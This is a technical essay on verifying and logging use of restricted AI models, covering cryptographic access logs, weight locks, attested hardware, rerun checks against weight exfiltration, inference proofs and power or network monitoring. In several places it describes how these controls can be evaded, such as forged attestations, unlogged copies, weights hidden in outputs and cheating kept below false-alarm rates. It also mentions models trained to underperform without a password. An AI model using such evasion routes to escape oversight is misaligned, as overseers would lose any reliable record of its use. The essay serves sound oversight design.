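Many security researchers think that nobody should build such access, however good the cryptography. The best-known statement of this view is *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), whose subtitle describes requiring government access to all data as "mandating insecurity". Its 15 authors, who include some of the most respected people in the field, listed questions that policymakers should have to answer first and asked for "a concrete technical proposal", as quoted in Statewatch's *SURVEILLANCE*. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) repeats the objection that lawful access is incompatible with the confidentiality that end-to-end encryption promises.

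The objection is partly that a message is no longer private between two people if a third party can read it, and that third party may be careless, corrupt or hacked. A retrospective system also has to give up forward secrecy, which many secure messaging apps provide by deleting old keys so that someone who steals a phone can't decrypt earlier messages. In a retrospective system, every message can be opened for as long as somebody stores it.

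In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) replies that police already get into encrypted systems, without accountability, by exploiting software flaws or secretly adding themselves to conversations. He proposes replacing this with an open route in which the messaging company publicly logs each warrant it accepts. Each entry gives the country, the reason, the dates and a cryptographic commitment to one device. The company then sends that device the opened commitment and a proof that the warrant is in the log. If both are correct, the app silently uploads the user's messages to the police until the warrant expires.

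This scheme needs only basic cryptography and has no master key. Each entry covers one device, so mass surveillance would show up as a huge number of entries. The company can add fake entries to hide the exact number, so it can overstate the amount of surveillance but not understate it. An oversight board in each country compares the entries with the real warrants. Messages the user has already deleted stay deleted, so forward secrecy is preserved. But the police get nothing from an offline phone, and everyone has to trust that the app won't upload without a log entry.

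*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a scheme intended to make abuse laborious. The police must already have the locked phone. They then need approval from several custodians, such as courts and civil rights groups, to learn which randomly chosen strangers' devices can help unlock it. Officers must find those devices and ask their owners to take part. A government could do this for a murder investigation but probably not for a million phones. An earlier proposal by Wright and Varia would require the police to solve a mathematical puzzle costing between $1,000 and $1 million for each message.

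Green also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, and his work with Kaptchuk and Van Laer supplies some of the specifics it asked for. In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk argues that the debate stalled because nobody had defined what a safe system would have to do. Green and colleagues deliberately leave open whether anyone should deploy one. They also concede that determined criminals can encrypt a message themselves before putting it into the official app, so the agency would decrypt it and find more ciphertext.

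The objection is strongest against master keys and retrospective access, and the prospective scheme avoids both. Kleppmann's proposal has no master key either, but it gives the police any old messages still stored on the phone when the warrant takes effect. Both designs require every user's app to contain code for copying private messages to the police. A public log can show that this code was used too often, but it can't restore the privacy people have lost.

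The argument of *Keys Under Doormats* counts much less against accountable access to a restricted AI model than against police access to encrypted messages. End-to-end encryption keeps out everyone but the sender and recipient, so police access requires creating a new way in. An AI operator can already run its model whenever it likes, and requiring a record of every call would restrict that access. The argument applies with more force to customers' stored prompts, which are private in the same way as messages.

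### From one message to a whole model

Transparent decryption suits those stored prompts. Suppose the auditor in the 30-day example suspects on day 40 that a customer went beyond its approved targets on day 12. She could post a request to the log, and the trustees would decrypt only that day's prompts. The customer would see that she had read them. Praxis could do this without trustees. With 20 customers and one key per customer per day, 30 days of ciphertexts would take about 4.6 TiB, which an operator could easily store. The operator would still have to encrypt the real prompts, and if it never recorded a call, there would be no prompt to decrypt.

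Protecting the model in the same way would record its release but not its later use. The operator could encrypt the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up most of it, and have the trustees release the key only when a valid authorization record appears in the log. Suppose a customer with a 30-day authorization gets the key on day 1, then makes 3,000 calls a week on its own computers, shares the weights with a friend and continues after day 30. The log would contain one accurate entry with valid proofs, but no record of the calls or the sharing.

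One record is enough for an encrypted message, because copying the message doesn't reveal anything the record failed to cover. But when the encrypted data is a model, one record covers an unlimited number of future answers to questions nobody has asked yet. The trustees can't take back the key or learn what the customer used it for. The scope check θ doesn't help, because it would run once, before any calls were made. Witness encryption has the same limitation, since once a proof has decrypted the weights, they stay decrypted.

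Access to a model is therefore accountable only if the cryptography checks the log for every call or the weights never leave a place that enforces the check.

Checking every call fits the prospective scheme in one way, since an authorization record should exist before the call anyway. The same functions would also work here. The function p would check that both officers had signed and that the purpose was permissible, t would decide what the public sees, and θ would compare each call with the approved targets and dates. The log proofs are short enough to check for every call. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler want access to phones to be deliberately slow and laborious, but that would be impractical here, since a customer with 3,000 legitimate calls a week can't track down strangers for each one.

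The simplest version would encrypt each answer before it leaves the server. The trustees would help the customer decrypt it only after seeing the call in the log. This would stop somebody with a stolen password from getting an unlogged answer. It wouldn't stop an employee who could read answers on the server before they're encrypted, or one who had copied the weights.

Cryptography alone could stop that employee only if the model could not run without a log entry. This is possible in principle. Green and colleagues cite work by Goyal and Goyal that uses public ledgers to build one-time programs, which run on a single input and cannot be used again. A user would publish a commitment to the input, and the proof of publication would unlock the program for that input only. But the standard way to build such programs encrypts every logic gate separately. If a model does 100 billion multiplications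 for each word it writes, each multiplication takes 100 gates, and each encrypted gate takes 32 bytes, then every word would need a new program of about 320 terabytes. The trustees could instead hold shares of the weights and compute each answer together, so that no machine ever had the whole model, but they would have to exchange messages throughout billions of multiplications.

Keeping the weights in one controlled place takes far fewer resources. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes such an arrangement for data from people's phones. A phone encrypts its data before uploading it, and a protected program called a ledger releases the keys only for uses the data's access policy allows. The service provider signs both the policy and the ledger's code and publishes the signatures to a transparency log. Before uploading anything, the phone can check the ledger's attestation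 and the log's inclusion proofs.

For a restricted model, the trustees could release the key to the weights only to a server that attests to running approved software. The public log would contain the hash of that software, and outsiders would have inspected the code to confirm that it records every call before answering. The log would also show which servers had received the weights, and the software on each server would produce the record of calls. The trustees would only have to make a decision once, when a server starts, and hardware and software next to the model would check each call.

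Unlike Alice, who encrypts her own messages and wants the encryption to work, the operator is the party the auditor distrusts. The operator trains the model, so it has the weights in readable form before anyone encrypts them. No later log entry can show that it deleted every earlier copy. The protected server would have to hold the weights from the moment training ends, or the auditor would need another way to find out whether a copy is running elsewhere.

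## Locking the capability in the model or the hardware

A log entry that unlocks a model once can't control how people use the model afterwards. A lock that keeps working has to be in the weights or in the hardware that runs them. A lock in the weights can make a leaked copy less dangerous, but only a lock in the hardware can also record each call.

### Weights that need a key

Early locks used passwords. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that this lock was weak, because training on a few demonstrations of the hidden skill was enough to make the model use it without the password.

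El Feghali and colleagues propose Tiered Language Models, in which the secret is a rearrangement of the weights. The order of the weights affects what a model computes. For example, suppose a toy model adds a to its input and then multiplies by b. With a = 3 and b = 2, an input of 5 gives 16. Swapping the values of a and b changes the output to 21.

Let θ be the list of a model's weights. A key K lists pairs of positions to swap, and C_K(θ) is the list after the swaps. The public runs the model with θ, while key holders run it with C_K(θ). The swaps cover about 5% of the weights. Each swap exchanges a neuron with one in another layer, or an attention head (a part of a layer that decides which earlier words to use) with a head in another layer.

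Swapping the weights of a finished model would only wreck it, so training has to prepare for both arrangements:

1. Both versions learn from ordinary public text. The training program adjusts the swappable 5% using only the keyed version's errors, and the other 95% using both versions' errors equally. Nothing tunes the 5% for the public version, so it learns to rely on the rest.
2. The program freezes the 95% and trains the 5% on restricted material, in the keyed arrangement. It minimizes L = L_private + βR. L_private is the keyed version's error on that material, R measures how far the public version's predictions have drifted since stage 1, and β sets how much drift counts.

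El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights and taught the keyed versions three harmless skills.

| What the keyed version learned | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow instructions (share of comparisons won) | 650 million | over 85% | about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | recalled all 400 | recalled none |
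| Spanish | 650 million | improved steadily | no improvement |

The two win rates add up to roughly 100%, so the AI judge was probably comparing the two versions with each other. If so, the 15% shows how much better the keyed version did than the public one, not how well the public one does by any outside standard.

Training both versions at every step would double the training compute. Training the keyed version only once every 20 steps adds about 5%, and the keyed version ends up nearly as good. The public version of the 180-million-parameter model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality. The method also allows several keys, with each higher key unlocking everything below it. An operator with three tiers of approved users, like Anthropic, could in principle give each tier its own key.

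The lock held up in three tests against attackers who had all the weights but lacked the full key. Training on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. Knowing most of the key helped barely more than knowing very little of it. Inspecting the weights gave partial clues about which ones belonged to the locked part, but not about how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues caution that they have no proof of security and that a determined attacker could try much more.

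They also contrast the first of these results with the failure of password locks, but the two aren't directly comparable. Invented biographies are unrelated, so learning 200 of them can't help anyone guess the rest, whereas someone who has seen 200 worked exploits may well manage the next one. For a restricted capability, we need to know whether a locked model relearns a skill faster than a model that never had it, and the experiment with biographies can't answer that. Models this small also have no dangerous skills to lock. The strongest public models are far larger, and the locked part may behave differently in them.

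### A key that leaves no trace

Even a perfect lock of this kind would prove nothing about use. A customer who has the weights and the key can run the model without keeping a log, and the key still works after the authorization ends.

The key is also easy to pass on. It lists positions but no weights, so for a model with 100 billion weights it would take up only about 266 KB. If it leaked, replacing it would probably require a new model, because the arrangement is fixed before training starts. The old key would still unlock every copy of the old model.

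Weight locks are more useful on the operator's own servers, where they protect spare copies. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a lock for models that are already trained. AdaLoc replaces a small set of the most influential weights with zeros, and the removed weights become the key. On a test of sorting images into 100 categories, a locked model scored 1.02%, about the same as guessing. The owner can update the model by changing only the key weights, so the lock still works after each update. AdaLoc disables the whole model rather than one skill, and its tests covered image classifiers and older, small language models.

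Wang and colleagues see such locks as a complement to protected hardware. The hardware protects the key and the running model, and the lock makes a copy useless outside that hardware, so an employee who took a backup disk would have a broken model. The hardware still has to record the calls.

### From start-up to log entry

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the machine's administrators can't read or alter. One example, Intel's TDX, encrypts the memory of whole virtual machines with keys that the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations, and to the connections between chips (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

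A restricted model could run on such a server as follows, with trustees who hold shares of the key that decrypts the weights:

1. The server starts. The hardware hashes the software it loads into the protected area. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The protected area creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the new public key and a fresh random number from the trustees. The GPU signs a report about itself.
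3. The trustees check that both signatures lead back to the manufacturers, that the random number is theirs, and that the measurement is on the public list of approved software. They then encrypt their shares to the server's new public key.
4. The protected area combines the shares, decrypts the weights and loads the model.
5. A customer sends a signed request, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it. The software looks up the authorization record and checks the user, both officers' signatures, the dates, the targets and the list of revoked authorizations.
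6. The model produces an answer, and the software holds it back. It writes the log entry, signs it with a key that exists only inside the protected area, and waits for an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. Then it sends the answer.

The random number in step 2 stops the operator from replaying an old statement. The public key in the same statement ensures that only the software the trustees approved can open their shares. If somebody cuts the network cable during step 6, the customer gets no answer.

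Employees have to send their requests through the same software as customers, so the log also covers internal tests on this server. An engineer who needs the model for research would have her own authorization record. This closes a gap that none of the earlier tools could, at least for copies of the model that exist only on protected servers.

Attestation measures the software only as it starts. If an administrator could log in an hour later and load a different program, the measurement would still match the approved software. The approved software therefore has to block new code and maintenance access, which makes faults harder to investigate. NVIDIA, for example, disables part of the tracing in its profiling tools in confidential mode.

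Machines in large systems also start and stop all the time, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* notes, so nobody could convene five trustees every time one starts. Each trustee would need a program that applies the checks automatically, and people would instead decide whether to add each new version of the server software to the approved list.

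### The model and the rules around it

The measurement has to cover more than the program that writes the log. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows that outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether a behaviour comes from its weights or from the software around them. Suppose a model on its own would answer a question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. The serving software multiplies the first probability by 1.5 and the second by 0.25, so users see 90% and 10%. Another model with no such rule could give the same answers.

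Camargo therefore proposes a signed statement that ties everything together:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here θ is the model's weights, I is the set of rules that filter or steer its answers, S is the settings for choosing each word, C is the serving code and t is the time. Whoever changes the rules also has to sign the change and record it in a tamper-evident log.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so an auditor might not be able to tell from a hash of the weights alone which of them answered a call. With the hash of the rules, the auditor could tell, and could also catch an operator that switched off Fable's safeguards for a favoured customer while logging the calls as ordinary Fable use.

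Camargo leaves it to auditors and regulators to read the rules and judge whether they are good ones.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a system of this kind since 2024. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone's own model, the phone can send it to a larger model on Apple's servers. Apple wanted to show users that nobody, including its own staff, could read what they sent. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system.

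Each server checks its software at start-up and runs only code that Apple has signed in advance. It has no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Apple publishes the measurement of every version in a public log, and a phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurement matches an entry in that log. Phones would therefore not send requests to a server running a version that copied them unless Apple had listed that version in the log, where researchers could find it because Apple also publishes the software.

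The phone plays the role that the browser plays for web certificates. In a restricted AI system, the trustees come closest to filling that role, because a server cannot run the model without their key.

Apple designed its system for nearly the opposite of accountability, though. Its servers delete each request after answering it. To gain access, a phone presents a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. An operator of a restricted model could keep Apple's method of proving what software is running, but that software would have to record who made each request.

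Outsiders would also need to see the code sooner. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging a version. In the 30-day example, the authorization could expire before any outsider had examined the code that was supposed to log the customer's calls. Trustees should insist on reading the code before they release a key.

Much of the assurance comes from people and procedures. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution, seals the machine with a switch that detects tampering, and inspects it again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) also published a report with the accounting firm Ernst & Young on its controls for preparing these machines for service, covering the year to April 2026. *PCC* (2024), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, called the design "exceptional", though its full title adds "not without flaws".

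In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, which are closer to the hardware that other AI companies use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that matter when somebody else owns the machines. The most sensitive components now need attestation from at least two independent vendors, rather than just a public-key signature from one manufacturer. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. According to Google Cloud, the software on the host machines is open source, so outsiders can read it too.

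Google's Private AI Compute similarly runs Gemini models inside protected areas on Google's own AI chips, and Meta's Private Processing does comparable work for WhatsApp. Both services show that protected inference works for very large numbers of people. But they also exist to keep users' data private, so they don't show that anyone has used protected inference to hold an operator to a rule about access.

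### What protection costs

Companies use protected hardware because computing directly on encrypted data is still far too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. Protected hardware decrypts the data inside the chip and computes on it at nearly normal speed.

The slowdown comes mostly from moving data and instructions, since the GPU calculates as fast as before. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, found that every instruction sent to a protected GPU took at least 12 millionths of a second longer. In a stripped-down test with about 181 instructions per step, sending them one by one made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them into a single package cut the slowdown to 4%. Running a large model across several GPUs also requires encrypting the traffic between them, and bundling can't remove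 that delay. One model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a bigger loss in an ordinary cloud set-up. At a steady rate of requests, two models lost 15% and 17% of their normal speed. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as a share of the slower, protected speed. The first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to appear. The tests were run with Secure Boot, one of the start-up checks, switched off, so they don't show whether the set-up is secure.

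| Test | Hardware | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors without a GPU | under 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPUs | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 in Google's cloud | 10–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 GPUs, training | 10–13% |

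The penalty for a restricted model may be towards the high end of the range. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested the H200 GPU, found that the penalty was high for short inputs and small batches of requests and fell as they grew. A model with 20 approved customers will often have few requests to process together. But its operator controls the whole system and has the resources to tune it. *EnclaveX* added its own attestation software without slowing the answers further. None of these tests included a wait for witnesses to sign the log, which would delay each answer but take up little of the GPU's time.

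An operator could tolerate a loss of 10% or even 20% on a model it already withholds from most paying customers, so that loss is a weak reason not to run restricted models this way.

### Chips that lock a model from birth

The six steps start with encrypted weights, but the operator trained the model and may have kept a readable copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that would prevent this by encrypting the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model on those chips, but any weights that left a chip would be encrypted. To release the model, the developer would need a key from an oversight body, or from several parties who had to agree.

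For a restricted model, the developer, its government and a foreign regulator could each hold part of that key. No single party could then release the model, and a thief who copied the encrypted files could not run them.

But model locking only controls where the weights can go, so it doesn't stop misuse by the developer itself. An employee with access to the training machines could still ask the model for exploits there. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend other controls alongside it, including a more ambitious device called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. That processor could presumably also block any answer that hadn't been logged, which would extend the record to the training machines.

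Neither device exists yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking would take one to five years of research and flexHEG several years. Governments would then have to require developers to use the new chips, because otherwise a developer could train an unlocked model on ordinary chips.

Offline licensing could arrive sooner. Each chip gets a fixed budget of computation. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply unless an outside authority issues a new licence. This would limit one problem with releasing weights to a customer, since the customer's chips could stop working at about the end of its 30 days. A version based on a firmware update might take less than a year to develop, but it would be easier to tamper with. Offline licensing would also count calculations rather than calls, so it couldn't show what the customer had asked.

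### When the operator owns the machines

Attestation verifies which software is running, but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing, among other systems. Trustees who checked only the measurement could send the key to the wrong computer. They should also check that the machine is on a list of inspected hardware, as Apple does with its ledger, though a list helps only if each machine can prove which entry is its own.

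The machine's location matters because people with physical access to a server can break its protections. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers did this on Intel and AMD systems and forged attestations on Intel's TDX.

Confidential computing is usually bought by customers who rent machines from a cloud company and don't want its staff to read their data. The cloud company has physical access to the machines, but it has little to gain from spying on one customer and much to lose. With a restricted model, the operator is the party under suspicion, and it may own the building, employ the guards and have years alone with the hardware. If it can forge an attestation, it can run software that leaves chosen calls out of the log while the auditor receives signed statements that the approved version is running.

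Apple contains such attacks by having each phone encrypt its requests for only a small group of servers, so an attacker who compromises one server sees a small fraction of all requests and can't choose whose. This doesn't work well for model weights, because every server or cluster that answers calls needs the whole model. An attacker who successfully attacks one cluster can get a complete copy and run it anywhere without a log.

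The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the operator physically secure the servers. Amazon already hosts Mythos 5.2 for public-sector teams, so an operator doesn't need to own the machines its model runs on. But a business partner is a weak safeguard, and a regulator would also want seals, cameras and surprise inspections. These would make tampering riskier for the operator. That is a weaker guarantee than the cryptography seems to provide, but it may be enough for a regulator that can punish any tampering it finds.

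A rival state would still have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, two American companies whose signatures the arrangement depends on. Apple requires two independent vendors, and a similar rule might address this by having the rival supply one of the two security chips. But the operator would then have to install a foreign government's hardware next to its most closely guarded model, and the US government seems very unlikely to allow that.

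## Finding uses that are missing from the log

Even if every protected server records its calls perfectly, the operator may be running another copy of the model on a machine that keeps no log. The log's completeness is the hardest part of the claim to prove because a missing call leaves the auditor no entry to check for a forged signature or a wrong date. She has to look for traces of the call elsewhere, such as network traffic that matches no entry or a chip that was busy when the log shows it idle.

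*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes checking whether the uses a state or company declares comply with the rules from checking whether it has undeclared uses. A declaration can be false, or it can truthfully describe a forbidden use. Undeclared work can run on known computers or hidden ones. All four possibilities apply to the 30-day example.

| Question | In the 30-day example |
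|---|---|
| Is the declared use described accurately? | Did the restricted model produce the logged answer from the logged prompt? |
| Did the declared use follow the rules? | Were the targets on the customer's list? |
| Did known computers do undeclared work? | Did the operator's servers answer calls that nobody logged? |
| Are there undeclared computers? | Is a copy running in a building the auditor has never heard of? |

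An operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so even excellent evidence about logged calls is of little use if nobody looks for unlogged ones.

### Rerunning logged calls

An auditor can check a logged call by running it again. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor with the seed, the prompt and the model should get the same answer.

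In practice she may not. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. Occasionally the difference changes a token, and then everything after it changes too.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by feeding the whole logged answer back into the model in one pass. The model computes the probabilities at each position from the logged words before it, so a difference at one position doesn't affect later ones. This is also several times faster than generating the answer again.

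The auditor then checks whether normal rounding could explain each token. Suppose "port" covers the range from 0 to 0.60, "host" from 0.60 to 0.90 and "file" from 0.90 to 1. If the seed gives 0.599, the answer should contain "port", but a tiny rounding difference could have produced "host", so she accepts either. "File" is suspicious, even though about one seed in ten would produce it.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the check to catch an attacker who controls the server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. They tested it on four open models with 500 prompts from real chats. Only about 2% of tokens could vary once the seed was fixed, which left the attacker little room to hide anything. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of tokens.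 With the check in place, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A stolen copy can answer any number of unlogged calls, so slowing theft helps keep the log complete.

Their design keeps two Merkle trees: an "inference ledger" with an entry for each call and a "model ledger" with an entry for each version of the model. Whenever the server loads a prompt, an answer or a model into memory, it hashes the data and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. Other systems that use these entries keep their own copies of the hashes and look them up again later, so an attacker would have to break into all of those systems to delete an entry.

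The scheme assumes that the operator correctly logs all traffic between users and the server. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker could otherwise log the answer the model should have given and send the user something else. The rerun would still match the log perfectly. The scheme also assumes that the attacker can't choose the seeds or predict which calls the auditor will check.

### Audits by a disguised customer

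An auditor needs a copy of the model to rerun calls, and the model's owner may not want to give her one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that keeps the model hidden from her. She sends requests that look like any other customer's. As soon as an answer arrives, she reveals who she is and demands a proof.

To prepare for an audit, the server stores the scores behind each choice of token and sends every customer a commitment to them. The scores take up about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models. For a customer who makes 3,000 calls a week, with 2,000 tokens in each answer, that is about 6 GB a week. The server can delete the data if nobody asks for an audit by a deadline. If the auditor asks for one, the server recomputes the answer at full precision and proves how far the stored scores are from the exact ones. Using a cheaper model produces much larger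 differences than rounding does.

In tests, the method detected 42% to 99% of answers that came from a smaller model. It detected only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from a less precise version of the right model, but repeated audits raise the chance of detection. If the operator cheats on one request in ten and an audit detects 1% of the cheating it examines, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the operator, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of doing so at least once. Storing the scores slowed the server by no more than about 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answers, but the server has to produce them only for audited requests.

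Guo and colleagues assume that the operator cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. Somebody who wants one exploit has a different motive and needs far fewer requests. The auditor would also struggle to pass as an ordinary customer in a restricted programme with 20 vetted customers, unless one of them lent her its account. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a check of the scores might not show which safeguards were switched on. Above all, the auditor samples only answers to her own requests, so she can't detect a call that someone else made on another machine.

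### Proofs of what the model computed

A cryptographic proof can replace the rerun, and such proofs have become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Per token and per weight, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, an earlier system. Solberg also compares Sable with FlashProve, a system developed by Anthropic.

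| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights |
| Speed on one GPU | about 44 tokens a second | about 111 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Keeps the weights secret | no | yes |
| Checks the random choice of tokens | yes | no |

The speeds aren't directly comparable. The systems ran on different GPUs, and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof also confirms only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. A looser optional check covers every token of a reply, but a reply the operator has cut short still passes.

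At Sable's price, proving 3,000 calls a week would cost $192. The restricted models are probably much larger, but an operator could afford to prove every call even at ten or twenty times that price. Keeping the weights secret is a bigger obstacle, because Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, which would take less than seven weeks at 3,000 proofs a week. FlashProve is zero-knowledge, so it suits a closed model better.

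Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the proof applies only if the operator serves that version. In Sable's test, the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. That seems tolerable, though nobody has measured the effect on the ability to find exploits.

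### Accounting for every chip

Reruns and proofs can check only the calls that the operator disclosed. To look for undisclosed calls, the auditor can try to account for each chip's time. She reruns the logged calls to estimate how much computation they needed, adds the declared research and the idle time, and compares the total with what the chips could have done.

An operator with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. If an auditor can account for that time only to within 2%, 14,400 chip-hours could remain unexplained. An exploit that occupies eight chips for half an hour uses four chip-hours, so 3,600 exploits could fit within the error. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect work on thousands of chips over several months, and they acknowledge that small uses of a frontier model could go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and similar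 sensors.

Sensors are improving, but mostly at finding secret training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one GPU's power supply and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the detector was easy to sabotage. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, it completely missed one kind of disguised training and raised no alarm on permitted work.

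Measuring a whole building's power use is less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training by the regular rhythm it produces in that power use. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

A secret request for an exploit has no such rhythm, and it uses a chip in much the same way as a permitted request. A current sensor could still reveal that a chip was working when the log shows it idle, but an operator could avoid this by making secret requests during busy hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses a more useful question for an auditor by deriving an upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a power reading.

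### Recording traffic at the boundary

An unlogged call usually needs a prompt to go in and an answer to come out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a verification system based on this. Cankaya designed it for rival states such as the United States and China, and assumes that each government may be colluding with all of its own companies.

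1. Inspectors fit a network tap, a device that copies passing data, to every cable between a group of servers and the outside. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch contains, such as a prompt and its answer or a file download.
3. The verifier picks stretches at random and demands the originals. If one is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check.
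4. The operator feeds the originals into a sealed group of computers inside its own building. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different machine there. All three rerun the calls and check them against the rules.
5. A result leaves only if the machines agree. Normally it shows just that the checked traffic was in order.

The tap records traffic before the operator decides what to log. If someone makes an unlogged call to these servers from outside, the tap's record will contain data that matches no log entry. The verifier can sample the traffic itself, which no method based on the operator's log allows.

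The proposal also avoids one weakness of attested hardware, because neither state has to trust the other's chips. Each state checks the results on its own machines. They share only simple parts that both can inspect, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal to both sides.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that has to intercept every link between a data centre and the outside world. The tap directly prevents the export of results from secret work inside, but not the work itself. Customers can also hide messages in their prompts, since they can write anything they like there.

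Cankaya adds an optional check on memory, since a hidden model has to be stored somewhere. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and times the replies. A server that had erased some of the data to make room for a model would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes one or two millionths of a second instead of about a tenth of a millionth. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, so the verifier could run this check only occasionally. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that reply times can be used to distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

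### What the taps depend on

The proposal relies heavily on guards and inspectors. They have to watch the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and which machines each person touches. Sensors have to detect radio signals and sounds that could carry data past the taps. Cankaya wants all this to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

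Cankaya doesn't expect to eliminate hidden channels, and considers it much more realistic to keep them below a few kilobits per second. That would protect the weights well, because a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit per second. But a 10-kilobyte exploit would leak in 80 seconds at that rate, and an engineer inside the perimeter could read it on a screen without sending anything across the boundary.

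One commenter on the LessWrong version of the draft objected that exact reruns require all software to behave identically each time, and that this burden would drive work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that software for answering requests is usually repeatable already if the conditions stay the same. The commenter accepted this for answering requests but not for training. Using a restricted capability mainly involves answering requests, so the objection has limited force here.

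False alarms are a more serious problem. AI inspectors would do part of the checking by judging whether a use was forbidden, and they will make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one call in a thousand and check 10,000 a day, they will raise ten false alarms daily. A cheater could keep its violations few enough to pass for false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya acknowledges that cheating is hard to tell from malfunction and wants both sides to agree in advance on an investigation procedure, but the draft doesn't supply one.

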